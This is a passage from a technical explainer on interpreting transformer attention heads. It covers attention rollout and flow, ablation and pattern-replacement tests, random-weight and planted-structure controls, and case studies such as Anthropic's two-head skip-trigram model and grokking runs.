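| 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 169 | 169 |
| 3 | 2,197 | 28,561 |
| 6 | 4.8 million | 138 billion |

These counts leave out the choice of which tokens the information passes through, and they apply only to models without MLPs.

Most paths through more than one head may contribute very little. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns in a two-layer model and prevented information from passing through more than one head. This removed all 144 virtual heads but had only a small effect on the loss. The test doesn't measure the effect of Q- and K-composition, because it keeps the attention patterns they helped to form. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

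### Attention rollout and attention flow

Two methods try to correct for this mixing by tracing attention back through the layers to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced both. They first average the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer, although the methods can also follow individual heads. They then give half of the total weight to the residual stream, which carries each token's vector forward unchanged:

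A = 0.5 × (average attention pattern) + 0.5 × I

Here I is the identity matrix, in which each token attends only to itself. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer up to layer *L*:

rollout = A_L A_(L−1) … A₁

Attention rollout adds up the weights of all paths from an input token to a position in a later layer, where a path's weight is the product of the attention weights on its links. Attention flow treats the links as pipes with limited capacity and calculates the most that could flow between the same two points. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest link.

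#### What the methods assume

Rollout assumes that attention weights show how much information moves, that the residual stream always contributes half, and that MLPs do not mix or discard anything that matters. It also ignores how W_V and W_O transform the information. Flow relaxes the assumption that information moves in exact proportion to the weights, but otherwise makes the same simplifications.

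The induction example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each layer has one head, and each head puts all its attention on the intended token. For the last A in "X A B C A", rollout gives:

| Input token | Rollout | What the token does |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | Nothing |
| First A | 0.25 | Makes the key at B match |
| B | 0.25 | Supplies the answer |
| C | 0.25 | Nothing |
| Last A | 0.25 | Supplies the query |

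C receives credit because the first-layer head copied it to the last A, but the induction head doesn't use that copy, so replacing C with an unused letter wouldn't change the prediction. The first A matters because it affects a key, but rollout gives it credit as if its information had travelled through the values. Flow also gives these four tokens equal scores. Both methods trace a possible route for information but leave out how Q- and K-composition determine the attention pattern.

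*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

#### How well they work

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should choose singular because of "key". They replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then compared this measure of importance with attention from the token used for the final classification. The average rank correlations were:

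| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention was informative in the first layer, where each vector still represented its token, but much less so in later layers. Rollout and flow were more informative than raw attention in every layer after the first, and in the last layer they did about as well as raw attention had in the first. In a different model, a small version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, all three had correlations below 0.15 with a gradient-based measure of importance.

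These models let each token attend in both directions. In a language model whose tokens can only attend backwards, more positions can attend to early tokens, so both methods give those tokens more weight unless researchers correct for it. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a competing method, adapted rollout to such a model. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1 in finding the relevant text, compared with 73.7 for the new method. Rollout also doesn't take the model's output into account, so it can't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. Flow's calculation time grows with the fourth power of the text length, so doubling the text makes it about 16 times slower.

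### Whether depth or abstraction is the problem

Later heads can use more abstract features, so it is easy to confuse the effect of depth with the effect of abstraction. The 40-layer model that Olsson and colleagues studied has examples that separate them. All three heads below can copy repeated random tokens, but two also make looser matches:

| Head | Layer | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | Identical tokens |
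| Translation | 7 | Words with the same meaning in English, French and German |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | Lines built from the same kinds of word |

The heads in the paper are selected examples, but they show that a head can be deep in a model and still have a simple rule. The literal head is much deeper than the translation head but easier to describe, because its rule needs no features more abstract than tokens. The pattern-matching head, for which the paper gives two different layers, can match "January bird" with "April fish", since both name a month and then an animal. In tests on similar lines, about 65 percent of its attention went to the correct positions.

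The depth at which induction heads form also changes with model size. They formed in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the layers in the 24- and 40-layer models. A head's layer number is therefore a poor guide to how abstract the head is unless the model's size is also known.

Depth can make a pattern hard to read even when the task involves no abstraction. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies repeated look-ups in strings such as "baebcabebdea". The first look-up starts from the last letter, *a*, finds the previous *a* and returns the letter after it, *b*. The second starts from that *b*, finds the *b* before it and returns the next letter, *c*. Each step follows an exact rule, but someone who saw a head attend from the final *a* to *c* would find the link puzzling without knowing about the first look-up. Under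 a widely used conjecture about parallel computation, the depth that transformers of limited width need grows with the number of look-ups, but only logarithmically.

Some kinds of complexity don't require extra depth. For example, an induction head might match the last several tokens instead of one, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for any number of tokens. Depth therefore matters most when one step depends on the result of another. That dependence makes it hard to trace where a head's information came from. This is a separate problem from abstraction, which makes it hard to name what the head is matching.

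#### Whether late layers become readable again

The evidence on late layers is mixed. Raw attention matched token importance a little better in the last two layers of Abnar and Zuidema's model than in the middle, but the results varied widely between sentences. Heads in late layers are more stable across training runs than those in the middle, perhaps because the late heads resemble one another. Neither result shows that a person could state a rule for what late heads attend to.

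Brunner and colleagues, however, found that the mixing of tokens continued to increase towards the end of BERT, and He and colleagues' automated descriptions of attention units were less accurate in deeper layers. The middle layers also contain some readable heads. Tom Lieberum, in another comment on the 2022 paper, reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. Some of the heads that are easiest to describe may therefore be at the depths where heads vary most between training runs.

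## How to tell unreadable structure from absent structure

When nobody can state a rule for an attention pattern, its structure may be unreadable or absent. A pattern with unreadable structure varies with the input in ways that affect the model's output but that nobody can predict. Structure is absent if the pattern carries no information that affects the output on the inputs tested. Both cases can produce the same heat map, so researchers have to intervene on the model to tell them apart.

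### Three claims about a head

Someone who says there is nothing to find in a head could mean any of three things:

| Claim | What would have to be true | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern carries nothing | Fixed weights that ignore the input would serve the model just as well | Replace the pattern |
| The head does nothing | The model predicts just as well without the head's output | Remove the output |
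| The model has not learned the task's structure | On new inputs, the model does no better than guessing or a simple statistical rule | Measure performance on new inputs |

Uniform attention shows why unreadable structure differs from absent structure. Suppose a head attends equally to every token in a string of 0s and 1s, and its value is +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. It writes 0.2 for a string with six 1s and four 0s, and −0.2 for one with four 1s and six 0s. The attention pattern is the same for every string of that length, so it carries no information about the digits. But the head still finds the more common digit, because it averages the values. Transformers can match brackets with uniform attention for a similar reason.

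A head can also contribute nothing in a model that has learned its task perfectly, if other heads perform the computation. A model that has only memorised its training examples, and so fails on new inputs, may still depend heavily on a head with a sharp pattern.

### Replacing the pattern

Researchers can test a pattern by keeping a head's value vectors and replacing its attention weights with uniform weights or with the head's average weights over many texts. If the average weights raise the loss, the way the head's weights vary between inputs matters, whether or not anyone can describe it. If the loss stays the same, the output doesn't depend on how the weights vary across those texts, though the head may still do something useful with fixed weights.

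Replacing a head's attention weights with their average across inputs preserves any fixed pattern, such as always attending to the previous token, while replacing them with uniform weights removes it. If only the uniform weights raise the loss, the head may follow a fixed rule that is easy to read.

Uniform weights are especially misleading for attention sinks. In the earlier example, a head gave 98 percent of its attention to the first token, and the weighted average of its value vectors had a length of at most 0.16. With uniform weights over 100 tokens, that length could be as much as 2.97 if the value vectors point the same way. The head's output, which had been close to zero, is now a large vector unlike anything later layers received from it in training, and the loss can rise sharply. The rise is evidence that the model depends on the head's output staying small, not that the head's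 attention pattern carried much information about the text.

Average weights avoid this problem because they keep most of the attention on the first token. But they also remove the useful behaviour of a head that is dormant except on rare trigger tokens. If the test texts contain few triggers, the loss will hardly change, and that behaviour will look absent.

Replacing the attention weights in a trained model tests whether that model relies on its learned attention. But a model can rely on a pattern that its task doesn't require. Training with uniform attention weights from the start, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, tests whether the task can be done without learned attention, because the rest of the model can adapt.

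### Removing heads alone and in groups

If zero ablation hurts performance but mean ablation doesn't, the head probably passes on no information about the input but adds a fixed vector that the model needs.

If removing a head changes nothing, another head may already supply the same information, or a later head may change its behaviour when the first one's output disappears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of result the "hydra effect", a name from 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues.

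*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. These are the outputs when X is 1:

| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters. A search for the smallest circuit that works could return A alone or B alone, and choosing the simpler circuit doesn't help because the two are interchangeable. But if X is 0, forcing A to 1 changes the output to 1, which could not happen if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 has the same effect, so both components matter. Activating a component when it would normally be inactive can therefore reveal an effect that doesn't show up when the component is removed.

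In a real model, nobody knows in advance which heads to test together. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Kadem and Zheng describe an alternative that Voita and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns a mask that switches heads on or off and rewards the model for using fewer heads. This avoids testing every group, but the remaining heads may also adapt during training, so the result may not describe the original model.

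A circuit's score is easier to interpret alongside the scores of random sets of heads of the same size. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a 16-head transformer that classifies jets, sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. A circuit of six heads reached an AUC of 0.953, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across 200 random sets of six heads, the average was 0.869, and eight sets did at least as well as the circuit. Others fell below 0.65. The circuit did better than most random sets, but its score alone is weak evidence that the model depends on those six heads in particular.

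### Negative controls

A negative control applies the same analysis to a system known to lack the structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

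For a neural network, the usual control is a copy with random weights. If *B* random copies go through the same analysis, the probability of a result at least this strong without training is estimated as:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough to reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat this control. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the control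 measures what training added.

Sparse autoencoders can also give plausible results on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated that feature. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and randomised models, although the gap was clearer in the smallest models.

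These scores were close to chance in a further control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding. A random transformer usually gives the same token similar vectors each time, and an autoencoder can turn this regularity into a feature that is easy to describe. The trained models differed from the random ones in how many different tokens activated a feature. Their features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

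Some methods do better on this control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for concepts in individual entries of a model's internal vectors. The search found none of its 175 concepts in random versions of Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 passed the threshold in a random Mistral model. In that Mistral model, a second search without a list of concepts returned one supposed feature, which grouped unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

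Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes part of an autoencoder at random values and trains the rest. In a test that used five features at once to recognise a concept, these autoencoders did only 3 to 8 percent worse than fully trained ones. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder learned the model's own features.

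These studies tested features and probes, not descriptions of attention patterns, but the same problem can arise with heads. If 2 percent of random heads fit a loose description by chance, a search of 144 heads will find about three. Untrained heads often attend almost uniformly, so a stricter control randomises a trained model's weights but keeps their overall size, as Heap and colleagues did in two of their controls. Another control shuffles the words in each text. If a head thought to link verbs to their objects scores the same on shuffled text, it may only respond to word frequency.

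### Positive controls

A method may find nothing because it is too weak, so researchers also need to test it on a model with structure they know is there. Tracr, a tool from Lindner and colleagues, can produce such models by compiling human-written programs into transformers (mentioned among recent work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, 2023). Researchers then know the right explanation before they start the analysis.

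Anthropic's toy model of attention superposition can serve a similar purpose. Its training data comes from five artificial heads whose OV weights and attention patterns the researchers generated themselves, so a method for separating shared behaviours should recover those heads.

If a method fails to find planted structure, its failure on a language model is only weak evidence that the model lacks structure. Researchers can also estimate the smallest effect the method can detect by weakening the planted effect until the method misses it. Success on planted structure is less conclusive, because compiled programs and artificial heads are tidier than what ordinary training produces.

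### Predicting attention on new inputs

Researchers test whether a pattern is readable by comparing a proposed rule with the head's attention on new inputs. To be useful, the rule has to be much shorter than the head's weights, because the weights always predict this attention exactly.

An error in the predicted pattern may not matter if the output doesn't depend on it. Researchers can account for this by putting the rule's pattern into the model and measuring how much of the head's contribution it preserves:

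recovery = (loss with average pattern − loss with the rule's pattern) / (loss with average pattern − original loss)

For example, if the original loss is 3.00, the average pattern raises it to 3.10, and the rule's pattern gives 3.02, then the recovery is 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent comes from structure that the output uses but the rule doesn't describe. This calculation works only if the average pattern raises the loss. If it doesn't, the rule may still predict attention accurately, but the output doesn't depend on what the rule predicts.

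### A worked example

This example uses an invented model and invented numbers. The model has one attention layer and no MLP, and it processes English and French text. On an English text of 100 tokens, head A gives each token about 1 percent of its attention, so its heat map looks blank.

Each English token has a value of +1, and each French token has a value of −1. The head multiplies its weighted average of these values by 3 and adds the result to the logits of all English words relative to all French ones. Head B does the same. On English text, the two heads together raise the logits of English words by 6 relative to French ones.

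Suppose choosing the right word within a language costs a loss of 3, and the model would otherwise consider both languages equally likely. The total loss is then:

loss = 3 + ln(1 + exp(−lead of the correct language))

The researcher tests the heads on English text and at a point inside a French quotation, where 80 tokens are English and 20 are French:

| Change to the model | Loss on English text | Loss inside a French quotation |
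|---|---|---|
| None | 3.002 | 3.095 |
| Head A attends uniformly | 3.002 | 4.068 |
| Head A's output set to zero | 3.049 | 3.274 |
| Both heads' outputs set to zero | 3.693 | 3.693 |

On English text, making the attention weights uniform changes nothing, so the pattern carries no information there. Removing head A alone raises the loss by only about 0.05, which makes it look unimportant. Removing both heads raises the loss by 0.69, about 15 times as much, because either head is enough to make French words unlikely.

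Mean ablation over English texts would miss even this. Replacing both outputs with their English average would leave the loss at 3.002, because the outputs are the same for every English text. The average over equal numbers of English and French texts would be zero, so using it would have the same effect as removing the heads.

When the head attends from a French token, it gives each French token nine times as much attention as each English one. The 20 French tokens together receive 180 / (180 + 80), or 69 percent, of the attention, but no single token receives more than 3.5 percent, so the heat map looks diffuse. Uniform weights do more harm here than removing the head, because they would give the French tokens only 20 percent of the attention, and the head would then push the model towards English in the middle of a French sentence.

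The researcher can now propose the rule that a token gives nine times as much weight to each token in its own language as to each token in the other. Under this rule, a French token in a text with 50 tokens of each language should give 90 percent of its attention to French tokens. If this holds in new texts, the pattern is readable.

An untrained copy of head A might also have attended almost uniformly on English text, and replacing its pattern there would also have changed little. Neither the heat map nor the replacement test on English text could have distinguished the two heads.

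### Three cases

#### A model that made sense only when both heads were read together

In 2023, Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. The skip-trigrams all began with the same token, here called S, but had different endings:

- S … A → X
- S … B → Y

Two skip-trigrams can share an earlier token S but have different endings, one after A and the other after B. A head that attends to S from both A and B can't produce both endings, because what it writes depends only on the attended token. When there were more such skip-trigrams than heads, each seemed to be spread over at least two heads. Anthropic described this as attention superposition and warned that studying one head alone could be misleading. With more skip-trigrams, the diagrams of the heads soon became too complex to read.

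Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reports that the team then studied a simpler model with two heads and worked out its algorithm. One head always attends to the current token and raises the ending that would follow if S had appeared. The other attends to S when it is present and writes nothing. When S is absent, it attends to the current token and cancels what the first head wrote:

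| Text | Self-attending head | Switching head | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S … A | Raises X | Writes nothing | Predicts X |
| No S … A | Raises X | Lowers X equally | No preference |

Two heads can therefore handle many of these skip-trigrams without error. Anthropic was no longer certain that superposition was the best description of the original example.

Either head would be easy to misread alone. The self-attending head seems to predict X after every A, regardless of S. The switching head stops cancelling that prediction when its attention moves to S, but because S contributes nothing, this can look like an attention sink. Without the switching head, the model would predict X after every A.

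The trained models were less tidy than this description, because each head handled some of the skip-trigrams instead of playing one role throughout. Even so, the structure was there all along. A contributor to the discussion around *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* blames the habit of treating a one-layer model as a set of skip-trigrams, and warns more generally, "You might just not understand the algorithm".

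#### A puzzle caused by poor training

The July 2023 notes also resolve a puzzle in a small non-transformer model with no attention heads. When Anthropic trained it on up to about 1,000 examples, it memorised them, and when they used more than about 10,000, it learned general features of how the data were made. For dataset sizes in between, the researchers couldn't tell what the model was doing.

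This worried them because they thought neural networks store features as directions in their internal vectors, and the model seemed to be a possible counterexample. They retrained it with various learning rates and found solutions with lower loss. The puzzling behaviour had arisen largely because the earlier training failed to find the best solution.

For the better-trained models, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, roughly 50 times the number at which the model had seemed to start generalising. The form of memorisation also changed gradually, from storing each example separately to storing clusters of related examples, because the examples became too similar to store exactly as their number grew.

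Anthropic expects such failures to be less common in realistic models, because this one had very few internal dimensions, which made it unusually hard to train. It also describes these notes as preliminary. Still, changing the learning rate or training for longer is a useful check for attention heads. If the loss falls and the pattern becomes clearer, the earlier pattern may have come from incomplete training rather than a complicated rule.

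#### A simple structure that also appears in failed runs

The opposite mistake is to treat a tidy structure as evidence of successful learning. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers with four heads on addition modulo 97. Of the runs they studied, 29 eventually generalised, while seven memorised their training data but never generalised. For each weight matrix, the researchers counted the directions that hold 99 percent of its total squared size:

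| Weight matrix | Runs that generalised (average) | Runs that never generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Query weights | 4 | 4 |
| Key weights | 4 | 4, or 18–19 with weight decay of 0.1 |
| MLP input weights | 18 | 68–84 |
| MLP output weights | 12 | 61–79 |
| Unembedding | 24 | 62–73 |

The query weights have the same four directions in every failed run, so those directions are not evidence that the model learned an unusually simple rule for where to attend. The averages could suggest that it did, because they come only from 14 of the runs that generalised.

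Mehendale and Chopra attribute this to the design of the task. The model gives its answer at the equals sign, which is always the last token, so only the attention from that position matters. The equals sign has the same vector in every sum, so each head has only one relevant query. At any training step, the gradient can change a head's query weights along only one direction, and likewise its key weights, so four heads give four directions.

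The key weights are an exception when weight decay is low, because they keep some of their random starting values. With the learning rate used here, a weight that received no gradient would keep about 8 percent of its original size after 25,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1, but less than 0.1 percent at 0.3.

The failed runs also cast doubt on a possible early sign of generalisation. A measure of how closely the embedding follows regular waves rose before nearly every successful run generalised, but it also rose in all seven runs that never did. The MLP and unembedding weights did differ clearly between the successful and failed runs.

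This control is also limited, because the seven runs learned their training data perfectly and so have some structure. They help identify what distinguishes generalising from memorising, but showing what training changes would require an untrained network.

### Why claims of absence are limited

A single intervention that changes the output shows that a head matters on some input, but no single test can show that the head never matters, because a different method, unit of analysis or set of inputs might reveal an effect.

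#### The method

Arbitrary choices can change which circuit an automated search finds. One method, ACDC, works backwards through a model and discards connections that seem not to matter. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that changing only the order in which ACDC processes the heads within a layer led to substantially different circuits, probably because some heads can stand in for each other. A faster method, EAP, gave different circuits when only the names in the test sentences changed. A head's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

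Failing to find a short description also doesn't prove that none exists. For example, the structureless errors in the proofs about finding the largest number have no known pattern, but someone may find one.

#### The unit

Anthropic's two-head model shows that a computation can be hard to recognise in either head alone but clear when the two are examined together. A single head may also be too large a unit if it has several behaviours that cancel out when averaged. A test of single heads that finds nothing therefore does not rule out structure in groups of heads or in parts of a head.

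#### The inputs

Rare behaviours are easy to miss. If a head matters on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 tokens has about a 37 percent chance of containing no example. If the sample contains one example and the head reduces the loss on that token by 2, removing the head raises the average loss by only 0.0002. Researchers can instead look at the tokens whose loss changes most, but they still can't detect a behaviour that their texts never trigger.

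A useful claim that structure is absent states what the researchers tested and how small an effect they could have detected. For example, they might report that replacing a head's pattern with its average changed the loss by less than 0.001 on a million tokens of news text, and that the same test detected a planted effect of 0.002. That would be good evidence that the pattern contributes little to predicting news text on average, but the pattern might still matter for code or for a few rare words in the news.
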